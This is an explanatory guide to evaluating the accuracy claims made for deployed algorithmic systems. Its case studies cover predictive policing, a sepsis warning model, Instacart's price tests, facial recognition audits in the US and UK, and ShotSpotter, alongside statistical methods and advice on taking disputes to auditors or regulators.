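A stronger baseline, such as fixed boxes on the blocks with the most past crime, might also have beaten the software. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime occurred on 4.5 per cent of the city's blocks. In Plainfield, the robbery and assault boxes covered about 2 per cent of the city at any given time, and 14 per cent of those crimes happened inside them. If crime in Plainfield were as concentrated as in Seattle, fixed boxes on the 2 per cent of the city with the most crime would contain at least a fifth of it. This comparison somewhat favours the fixed boxes, because the Seattle researchers knew afterwards which blocks were the worst. But a map of the previous year's robberies would have been easy to make, and The Markup did not test one. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, told their chief that they could make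 similar predictions from experience.

### The founders' own trial

Several years earlier, the company's founders had tested their algorithm against a hard baseline, the predictions of crime analysts. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the comparison, which took place in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Before each 12-hour shift, the algorithm and an analyst independently placed 20 boxes. To avoid the deterrence problem, the researchers ran silent tests, scoring boxes that officers never received.

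In Maidstone, Kent, 9.8 per cent of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes and 6.8 per cent inside the analyst's. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the figures were 4.7 and 2.1 per cent. Randomly placed boxes would have contained about 1 per cent of crimes in the Los Angeles division and 0.1 per cent in Maidstone.

These figures look much better than The Markup's mainly because they have a different denominator. Mohler and colleagues report the share of crimes that fell inside a box, while The Markup's headline figure was the share of boxes that contained a crime. By The Markup's measure, about 1 per cent of the algorithm's boxes in Los Angeles contained a crime, since it placed 4,680 boxes (40 a day for 117 days) and 46 crimes fell inside them. The professional analyst's 20 crimes work out at about 0.4 per cent, which is no better than the result that made PredPol look terrible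 in Plainfield.

The trial is good evidence that the algorithm could place boxes better than analysts, although people with a stake in the company ran it. It is weaker evidence that this reduced crime. In the second part, officers in three Los Angeles divisions patrolled the algorithm's boxes on randomly chosen days and the analysts' boxes on the others, without knowing whose boxes they had. Mohler and colleagues reported that patrols in the algorithm's boxes cut crime by 7.4 per cent, while patrols in the analysts' boxes had no significant effect.

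The 7.4 per cent is the estimated difference in crime between average patrol and none. The researchers calculated it from how crime changed as officers spent more minutes in the boxes, not by comparing the two kinds of day. Only the days were random. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and they probably had more of it on quiet days, so some of the apparent effect may be low crime leading to more patrol.

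The estimates for the algorithm's boxes and the analysts' boxes are also too imprecise to tell apart. An extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes in the algorithm's boxes (standard error 0.43) and 0.47 fewer in the analysts' (standard error 0.51). In a direct comparison in the Foothill division, the researchers counted 346 crimes over 62 algorithm days and 347 over 62 analyst days. A trial of this size could easily miss a difference of a few per cent, so the algorithm may still have helped. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evidence on crime programmes, nevertheless describes the 7.4 per cent as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

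### Patrol records in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police kept using PredPol after the trial, and in 2018 their civilian commission asked its inspector general to review the software. According to the resulting report, *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the inspector general had full access to the department's patrol data, unlike The Markup, but still could not determine whether PredPol reduced crime.

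The department's two systems for recording time in the boxes gave very different totals. For the Devonshire area, one gave 3,877 hours in a year and the other 901. For the Harbor area, the first gave 9 hours and the second 373. One system relied on officers entering codes when they arrived and left, which they sometimes forgot to do. The other tracked police cars automatically, but some boxes contained police stations, so it also counted time from cars coming and going there. The founders' trial had also relied on officers logging their own visits, so its patrol minutes may have had similar errors.

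Of 24,247 recorded visits in January 2019, about 74 per cent lasted less than a minute. Most were probably officers driving past. Over the previous year, recorded time in the boxes had risen by 41 per cent, while vehicle crime, the only kind the department used PredPol to predict, had fallen by 3 per cent. The inspector general sensibly drew no strong conclusions from this, since many other things affect car theft.

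The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that, seven months after the review, the Los Angeles Police Department announced changes to the programme. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020. The police chief gave cost during the pandemic as the reason, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020), so the dispute ended without a finding on whether the software worked.

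### Chicago's list of people

From 2012, Chicago's police used a model called the Strategic Subject List to estimate who was likely to shoot someone or be shot. They said little about how it worked but made claims about its accuracy. In May 2016 they told *The New York Times* that more than 70 per cent of the people shot in the city that year had been on the list, as had more than 80 per cent of those arrested for shootings.

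These percentages mean little unless we know how many people were on the list. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that everyone arrested in the four years before the calculation got a score, a total of 399,412 people by 2018. If the police were counting all of them, the claim means only that most people involved in shootings had a recent arrest, and a list of recent arrests would have produced the same percentages without a model. A useful test would have compared people with high scores to, for example, everyone with two arrests for violence.

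The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the first version, a 2013 pilot that referred 426 people to police commanders for preventive help. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared those 426 people with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The study is good evidence that the pilot didn't protect the people on the list. It is weaker evidence about the forecast itself, because a comparison group chosen for its similar risk should have similar outcomes if the police do nothing useful.

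When RAND's study came out, the police replied that they were already using version 5. This was a legitimate point, since RAND had tested an earlier version, but the police had no evaluation of version 5 to offer instead. The inspector general later found that nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5. A deployer that replaces its model faster than anyone can test it can always make this reply, so an investigator should immediately ask for the new version's results.

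The inspector general also called the scores unreliable, explaining that this meant unfit for practical use and was not a statistical judgement. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone could keep a high-risk score after years without an arrest. Officers also misunderstood the scores. One district commander thought about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the police's own data listed 16 per cent as gang members.

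The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said that a study had shown the databases to be ineffective. This overstated the evidence, because RAND's 2016 study covered only the first of six versions. The later versions may have been just as ineffective, but nobody had shown this by the time the programme ended.

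### A sepsis warning that hospitals could check themselves

Hospitals that buy a forecasting system already hold the outcomes needed to check its predictions, whereas police departments could refuse to share patrol records. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its own material, Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

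Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked a sepsis prediction model against their hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, defined sepsis by standard clinical criteria, and counted only the scores the model gave before sepsis began. The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

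At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33 per cent, and only 12 per cent of the flagged patients developed sepsis. Alerts issued at random for 18 per cent of stays would have caught 18 per cent of the cases, so the model did a little under twice as well as chance. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so it could have alerted doctors to something they had missed in just 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

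Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a reasonable objection to the figures for missed cases and false alerts, which depend on the threshold. But it doesn't explain the low area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Different definitions of sepsis probably explain part of the gap, since Epic had relied on billing codes.

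The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders is partly predicting the doctor's opinion.

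Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this inflated the original model's results, again at Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A vendor and a customer could therefore report 0.87 and 0.53 for the same model and patients, depending on which scores they included.

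A mediocre forecast can still be useful if people respond well to it. In a randomised trial in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the model's warnings to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and not for others. Patients whose warnings were shown got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial measured the combined effect of the model and the staff's response, including a pharmacist prompted to act, so it doesn't contradict the Michigan results. A better model might have helped more.

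## Testing a system from outside and in neutral laboratories

The Michigan researchers could check Epic's sepsis warnings because their hospital already had the patients' records. Investigators without records can sometimes produce their own evidence by testing a system with inputs whose correct answers they already know. They need only an ordinary customer's access and don't need the deployer's consent. But the deployer can nearly always reply that its own staff use the system differently.

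### How to run the test

1. Choose the test inputs, or probes, from the population the claim is about, and establish the right answers beforehand. Photographs of politicians are convenient because everybody knows who is in them, but they are much clearer than a face caught by a street camera.
2. Record the date, the version and every setting, including defaults.
3. Hold everything else constant. Two people comparing prices need to look at the same product in the same shop at the same moment.
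4. Repeat the test, because some systems answer the same question differently each time.
5. Work out how far chance alone could have moved the result.
6. Publish the probes, the script and the raw output, without personal data, so that the deployer can rerun the test.

Researchers do much the same when they record a platform's feed with sock-puppet accounts or question a language model to find out which version a company is serving.

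### Instacart's prices

In September 2025, the American groups Groundwork Collaborative (a think tank), Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union (a journalism non-profit) tested whether the grocery delivery company Instacart showed people different prices for the same goods. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the five tests, which covered three Safeway and two Target stores. Volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets and took screenshots of the prices. For one test they sat together in a conference room, so that their location could not explain any difference in price.

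About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and at most 23 per cent above it. One basket at a Seattle Safeway was priced at $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on who viewed it.

Only 193 of the 437 volunteers sent complete and correct screenshots. This makes the percentages less certain but hardly affects the main finding, since two valid screenshots are enough to prove that two people saw different prices. The estimate that the practice could cost a family of four $1,200 a year is much weaker. It comes from applying the typical gap between baskets, about 7 per cent, to a whole year's groceries. A family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket and would otherwise always have got the cheapest.

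Instacart did not deny the price differences. It told the investigators that the tests were short and random, involved only ten retailers and used no personal data, and that most customers saw "the standard price". Prices did not vary measurably with age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart, which is consistent with random assignment, although a sample of 193 could miss a small effect. Whether most people saw the standard price depends on which price was standard. In Seattle, 62 per cent of shoppers saw the highest of four prices for a box of crackers. Instacart could call that price standard and the other three discounts, while the investigators measured increases from the lowest price.

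Instacart also said that retailers set their own prices, but Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large the charge should be. It said those tests had ended.

On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was ending the price tests, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) points to a federal investigation and pressure from Congress. Both sides had already accepted that prices differed between customers, but nobody outside the company had verified that prices were assigned at random.

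### How many trials are enough

Had 40 volunteers all seen the same price, the investigators could not have concluded that everyone does. Suppose that a system makes an error with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the highest error rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

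(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who finds no errors in n trials can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. If 40 price checks all return the same price, up to 7.5 per cent of customers could still be seeing a different one. To support a claim of fewer than one error per 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error.

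If the test finds errors, the 95 per cent range is roughly the measured rate plus or minus 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of trials. An error rate of 20 per cent measured on 100 trials has a range of about 12 to 28 per cent. With 1,600 trials, the range narrows to about 18 to 22 per cent. The formula works badly for very small samples and very rare errors, for which statistical software has better methods.

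Both rules assume that the trials are independent. Ten photographs of one person are not ten independent trials, because a system that confuses that person with someone else in one photograph will probably do so in others.

### Amazon Rekognition

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was marketing to police. The ACLU compared photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 public mugshots, at a total cost of $12.33, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, or just over 5 per cent. The ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018) reports that six of the 28 belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus.

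*Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* (Suppe, 2018) reported that the ACLU had left the tool's confidence threshold at its default of 80 per cent. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, said police should use 99 per cent and treat a match as only one element of an investigation.

Amazon was right that the test could not show how many false matches police would get at a 99 per cent confidence threshold. But the ACLU had fairly tested what customers get with Amazon's default settings, and a recommendation in the manual doesn't establish what police forces do. Anyone could have repeated the test at 99 per cent for another $12.33, though 535 faces are too few to prove much. By the rule of three, even a repeat with no false matches would have been consistent with an error rate of about one person in 180.

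The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. Rekognition compared each politician with every mugshot, about 13.4 million comparisons in all, and made one false match per 478,000 comparisons, or one per 19 politicians. A police force with a larger database should expect more false matches per person searched at the same threshold.

The second test measured how well software guesses gender. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports that Amazon's software got the gender wrong for 8.66 per cent of the faces in a set of parliamentarians' photographs, and for 31.37 per cent of the darker-skinned women. Three other companies, which had done badly in an earlier audit, had since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

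Amazon mainly objected that guessing someone's gender is "facial analysis", and that Rekognition uses a separate tool to match faces. Amazon was right, and the think tank ITIF (2019) made the same complaint about the press coverage. A 31 per cent error rate in guessing the gender of darker-skinned women doesn't mean the software would match 31 per cent of them to the wrong mugshot. But Amazon also sold facial analysis, so the finding still counted against that product.

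VentureBeat reported two further objections. One was that the paper did not make clear which confidence threshold it used. This is a fair criticism of the paper's reporting, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Microsoft's software misclassified only 1.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. The other was that Amazon had tested an updated version internally and found "no difference" in accuracy between ethnicities. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the audit was wrong about the earlier version.

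### What NIST could settle

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports its tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on millions of mugshots, visa pictures and other government portraits.

NIST found that most of the algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. In database searches, they falsely matched African American women more often than other groups, according to ID Tech Wire. The gender test could not settle whether face-matching software had this problem too, but the NIST study showed that most of it did at the time.

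But some of the 189 algorithms NIST tested did much better than others. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* used NIST's data to argue that the best ones had "vanishingly small" differences between groups. This is consistent with NIST's own warning against generalising. A police force needs the result for the algorithm it uses, which it can't get from the average of all 189.

NIST had no result for Rekognition because Amazon did not submit it. According to Privacy SOS, Amazon said that customers use Rekognition as an online service, which nobody can download and test elsewhere. This explanation has some merit, since NIST runs the software on its own computers. But Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech* reports that Microsoft, which also sells online services, took part. Even a good result could still have been disputed, because police often search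 with poor surveillance images and NIST used posed portraits.

Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in June 2020 without accepting the critics' figures. The dispute ended without a finding on how often the product matched the wrong person at a 99 per cent confidence threshold.

### Forty-two alerts in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of it between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex researchers observed the last six, which produced 42 alerts that they could analyse. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, give the outcomes:

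| What happened after the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible and did nothing | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| An identity check showed that it was the wrong person | 14 |
| An identity check showed that it was the right person | 8 |

Eight of the 42 alerts, or 19 per cent, were verifiably correct. Nobody checked the identity of 20 of the people, so the evidence does not support news reports that the system was wrong 81 per cent of the time. If all 20 had been wanted, which is very unlikely, 67 per cent of the alerts would have been correct. Fussey and Murray themselves warned against reading "verifiably correct" as "correct". Officers checked the identity of the other 22 people, and the match was right for 36 per cent of them.

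The sample was also small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 10 to 33 per cent for 8 in 42 and about 20 to 57 per cent for 8 in 22.

According to Verdict, the police said the system made about one mistake in 1,000 cases and complained about the report's tone. They had seen a draft and declined to use their right of reply. They calculated their figure as a share of the faces scanned, not of the alerts.

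The two measures differed widely in a later deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, when the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The false positive rate was about one in 1,200 faces, but seven of the eight alerts were wrong. The first figure matters more to passers-by, and the second to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert.

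Fussey and Murray describe a third method, from an evaluation in South Wales, which counted an alert as false if the officers watching the screen rejected it. By that method, 16 of the 42 London alerts would be false, or 38 per cent. But the London officers accepted 26 matches, at least 14 of which were wrong, so their judgement was a poor substitute for ground truth.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

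The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police then had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, test their software, NeoFace from the Japanese company NEC. In the summer of 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past the cameras during five live deployments in London and Cardiff, most of them ten times. Because the laboratory knew who these participants were, it could also count the people the system missed, which isn't possible in ordinary deployments.

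*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) presents the results. Computer Weekly reported that the system falsely matched one person in 6,000 with the face-match threshold at 0.6 and 10,000 images on the watchlist. A smaller watchlist reduced the rate to one in 60,000. Accuracy did not differ significantly by race, age or gender at that threshold or above, but the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted that it did at lower settings.

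Big Brother Watch (2023) said the report confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could reduce by changing the settings. The police emphasised that such settings existed. Both descriptions fit the results, so the test had mostly settled what the software did, and the two sides went on arguing about whether police should use it.

The police's own figures have since improved greatly. In the year to September 2025, they made 962 arrests after deployments and recorded ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that they had scanned over 3 million faces, which works out to about one false alert per 300,000 faces. If every arrest followed a correct alert, about 99 per cent of the alerts were right. The 81 per cent figure that some critics still quote comes from an older system.

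However, eight of the ten people falsely matched were Black. Even if 40 per cent of the people scanned were Black, which is far above their share of London's population, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 80. The software is one possible cause. The watchlist is another, because a list with many Black faces gives the software more opportunities to mistake a Black passer-by for someone on it. A record of the watchlist's composition would help to distinguish between these causes.

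### Two tests of one system in Essex

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from Corsight. The force announced that it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat demographic groups equally. Big Brother Watch noticed that this number came from the NPL's test of software from a different company, NEC, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Different products calculate their scores differently, so a threshold that suits one is no guide to the right threshold for another.

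The force then commissioned two tests of the Corsight software, from the University of Cambridge and the NPL.

| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Police vans operating in Chelmsford | Video from the 2022 deployments |
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and cadets |
| People on the watchlist found at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89% |
| Was any group significantly more likely to be found? | Yes, Black people | No |

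Cambridge's results came first, and Essex Police paused its deployments. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that false matches were rare, but that four of the six people falsely matched were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. Chance alone would produce a disparity at least this large about 4 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence of bias.

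The gap between 51 and 89 per cent is too large for chance to explain. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes favourable conditions. The days were bright, the participants had posed for their watchlist photographs that day, and the organisers had told them not to look down at their phones. Even so, the detection rate varied from 84 to 93 per cent from day to day. The NPL tested how well the algorithm handled one set of recordings, while Cambridge tested a whole installation, including the vans, the cameras and where officers had parked. Both figures may well be correct, but Cambridge's is probably the better guide to what happens in Chelmsford.

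The NPL called the software "equitable" at threshold 55, where it produced seven false alerts in 3,988 walks with a watchlist of 180,000 images. Three people caused all seven, and the published averages imply that one Black woman caused five. The NPL acknowledged that seven alerts were too few to reveal a difference between groups. At threshold 45 there were 48 false alerts, and the rate was 3.5 per cent for Black participants and 0.1 per cent for White participants. Raising the threshold makes false alerts rare for everyone, but the relative difference between groups may remain.

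The NPL saw no false alerts at threshold 63. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,300 with a watchlist of 180,000 images, or about one in 13,000 with a more realistic 18,000. If each person's ten walks provide little more information than one, the test effectively had only 401 trials, and the upper limit for the smaller watchlist rises to one in 1,300.

A local data ethics committee advised Essex Police to bring the two teams together and find out why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force's public account of its decision, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), doesn't explain the gap in detection rates. It does say that Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, recommended against setting the threshold below 50 except in exceptional circumstances and saw no case for going above 55. Lowering it to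 51 would find 1.7 per cent more people, but he doubted that this was worth a rise of 0.23 per cent in false alarms. The false-alarm figure seems to be based on the watchlist of 180,000 images. With a watchlist of 18,000, the increase would be about a tenth of that, which weakens the case against lowering the threshold.

The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. By July, Corsight had reported 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If the count is complete, the false positive rate is probably below one in 118,000, well within the national limit of one in 1,000. The count can't show whether the system still misses half the people it is meant to identify.

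### When both sides accept the laboratory's answer

A laboratory can end a dispute if the parties agree beforehand on the data, the settings and the measure, and if the system they submit is the one in use. This happened with the software that British police use to search more than 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, helped to commission the National Physical Laboratory to test it. In December 2025 the ministry accepted the finding that the software misidentified Black and Asian people and women significantly more often than White men. It had little basis for objecting that the laboratory had tested the wrong software, because it had helped to commission the test and police forces were using the version tested.

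The remaining disagreement was about which version of the system the police should use. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased version because a more accurate one gave them fewer suspects. Better measurements could show how many leads the police would lose by switching and how many false matches they would avoid, but not how many false matches are acceptable for each lead.

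In April 2026, the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, and it did not have to resolve the accuracy dispute either. One claimant was Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped after the system mistook him for his brother, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. But the judges had to decide only whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights, as Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*.

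## Taking the dispute to an auditor or regulator

Inspectors general, public auditors and regulators can often make a police force open its files, which a laboratory testing its software can't do. Investigators who have run out of evidence may try to interest one of these officials, though the officials don't always answer the question the investigators asked.

### What these bodies can and cannot do

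| Body | What it can usually demand | What it can do with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Records and interviews from the government it oversees | Publish and recommend |
| Comptroller or state auditor | The same, including contracts and payments | Publish, recommend, and check later whether the agency complied |
| Financial regulator | Customer data and internal documents from the firms it supervises | Order changes and impose penalties |
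| Consumer protection agency | Documents and testimony from companies it suspects of deception | Sue or negotiate a settlement |

The European Commission has unusually strong powers, and it obtained X's internal emails and then fined the company. Chicago's inspector general has subpoena power but cannot change or end a city programme, according to the Associated Press' *Chicago Watchdog Harshly Criticizes ShotSpotter System* (2021).

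Auditors' ability to question staff matters almost as much as their access to records. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, on the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, auditors interviewed two of the vendor's employees and police officials up to the rank of deputy chief. They also compared the vendor's monthly scorecards with the police's internal log of alerts. The police replied in writing to two drafts, and the auditors published the final reply with the report. Investigators who ask for comment rarely get that much detail.

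But auditors can't obtain records that nobody made. The Los Angeles inspector general had all the police's patrol data and still couldn't tell whether PredPol reduced crime. A vendor may also keep information from its own customer. New York's auditors could not fully check where the ShotSpotter sensors were, because the company doesn't tell the police the exact locations.

Agencies can ignore recommendations too. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that New York City had only partly carried out the AI recommendations the state comptroller made three years earlier.

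### Getting a case taken up

Auditors mostly choose their own subjects, but many accept suggestions. The New York City Comptroller (2024) asks the public for suggestions on its website. Public pressure may also help. The Columbia Chronicle's *Chicago Inspector General report questions ShotSpotter’s value; ACLU concerned* describes the inspector general's report on ShotSpotter as a response to two months of campaigning by community organisers.

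A good referral is short and includes:

- the question, put in terms of the body's legal mandate (wasted money for an auditor, discrimination for a lending regulator, false advertising for a consumer agency)
- the analysis so far, with data and code, and its known weaknesses
- the particular records that would settle the question, and who holds them
- the date of the next decision on the contract

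The main outside study of ShotSpotter in Chicago and the inspector general's report both came too late to affect the city's extension of the contract. The police asked for the extension in November 2020, and the city extended the contract the next month, until August 2023. The study appeared in May 2021 and the inspector general's report in August 2021.

### Forty thousand dead ends

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones. Software flags sounds that might be gunfire and works out where they came from. An employee of the vendor, now called SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018 and put sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts.

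The MacArthur Justice Center, a non-profit law firm, analysed the city's dispatch records from July 2019 to mid-April 2021. According to its *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What's Next?*, police reported no gun-related crime after 89 per cent of alerts, and no crime of any kind after 86 per cent. That came to about 40,000 "dead-end" deployments.

The vendor hired Edgeworth Analytics to review the study. The firm's *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* objects that officers enter the outcome code when they close a call, and nobody updates it afterwards. If a wounded person leaves for hospital before the police arrive, the call may stay coded as "miscellaneous incident" even if officers later file a report at the hospital.

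Edgeworth tested this with 911 calls about a person who had been shot. Only 49 per cent of those calls ended with a gun-related code, both in districts with ShotSpotter and in districts without it. Some of the callers must have been mistaken, but the codes clearly miss many real shootings. If the codes also missed half of the gun crimes behind ShotSpotter alerts, the share of alerts involving a gun crime would rise from 11 to about 22 per cent. They may miss more than half, because a shot that hits nobody leaves less evidence. Edgeworth acknowledged in a footnote that its 911 figure left out other reports of gunfire, which make up over 90 per cent of the relevant calls.

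### Where the 97 per cent came from

SoundThinking says that ShotSpotter is 97 per cent accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. Edgeworth Analytics confirmed both figures, which it said were "based on actual customer feedback". In practice, an alert counts as correct unless the police tell the company it was wrong. According to Jonathan Manes, a lawyer at the MacArthur Justice Center, Chicago's police did not tell the company about any of the alerts that led to nothing.

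Edgeworth had considered this problem by comparing customers who report many potential errors with customers who report few, and found that the accuracy rate did not seem to depend on how much they reported. This comparison is of limited help because even a diligent department can report only the mistakes it recognises. An officer who finds an empty street can't tell whether the sound was a firecracker or a gunshot whose casings somebody picked up. Customer reports therefore give roughly a minimum for the number of false alerts.

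The company defines a false positive as an alert sent when there was no gunfire. This is the right definition, and the MacArthur Justice Center's dead ends don't meet it. But the company has no record of which alerts meet it either. In SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, the company argues that an alert is itself "digital evidence" of gunfire, which assumes the point in dispute. (In SoundThinking's *Why the MacArthur Justice Center Report is Wrong*, it gives the false positive rate as 5 per cent, probably a misprint.)

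Edgeworth also cites an estimate from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that people fail to report 88 per cent of gunfire to the police. The Brookings researchers used ShotSpotter's own data to count the gunfire, so false alerts would inflate their estimate.

### What Chicago's inspector general measured

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Of these, 41,830 had a recorded outcome, and in 4,556 that outcome was a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1 per cent of all alerts, or 10.9 per cent of those with a recorded outcome. The report's summary pairs the 9.1 per cent with the 41,830 alerts, and both the office's press release and SoundThinking's reply repeat the mismatch.

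The higher figure is probably fairer. The dispatch system tagged 8,379 ShotSpotter records as duplicates, and 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. The numbers are so close that these may well be mostly the same records. Another 766 alerts ended in reports of criminal damage to a vehicle or other property, which the inspector general did not count as gun-related. If bullets caused all of that damage, the rate would be 12.7 per cent.

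SoundThinking also objects that the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 made evidence harder to collect. The monthly figures offer little support for this objection. The share of all alerts with a gun-related outcome stayed between 7 and 11 per cent throughout, and was 9 per cent in January 2020, before either began. Edgeworth also found that the rate was fairly stable.

The MacArthur Justice Center says the inspector general confirmed its findings. The inspector general did confirm the count, but used the same dispatch codes, so Edgeworth's objection applies to both studies. Subpoena power couldn't fix this, because the police had no reliable way to connect an alert with what they learned later. The inspector general wrote that if missing records explained the low rate, the department's record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis".

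Reports of police stops provided new evidence. Only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 per cent, shared an event number with a recorded stop, and officers had recovered at least one gun in 152 of those cases. Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter without matching an alert. In a sample of 72 of these, 10 officers had cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. The MacArthur Justice Center combines the two groups to say that over 2,400 "stop-and-frisks" were tied to alerts. This total is too high, since the inspector general had warned that many of the 1,366 reports did not concern a particular alert.

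In the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence*, Deborah Witzburg, then the deputy inspector general for public safety, said the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". Even a detector that is always right has little operational value if officers always arrive too late to find anything. But if a detector leads officers to wounded people nobody has reported, it could still be worth having despite often being wrong.

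The report is good evidence that alerts rarely led to a recorded gun crime, but it doesn't establish how many of the other 37,274 alerts with a recorded outcome were gunfire. Critics tend to quote the inspector general's statement that the available data did not clearly demonstrate ShotSpotter's value, while SoundThinking tends to quote the caveat that it might not yet be possible to decide whether the system was worth buying.

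Someone could test accuracy by firing guns and setting off firecrackers at recorded times and places without warning the vendor's reviewers. Independent experts could also listen to a random sample of recordings and compare them with camera footage. The inspector general did neither because the office had set out to answer a different question.

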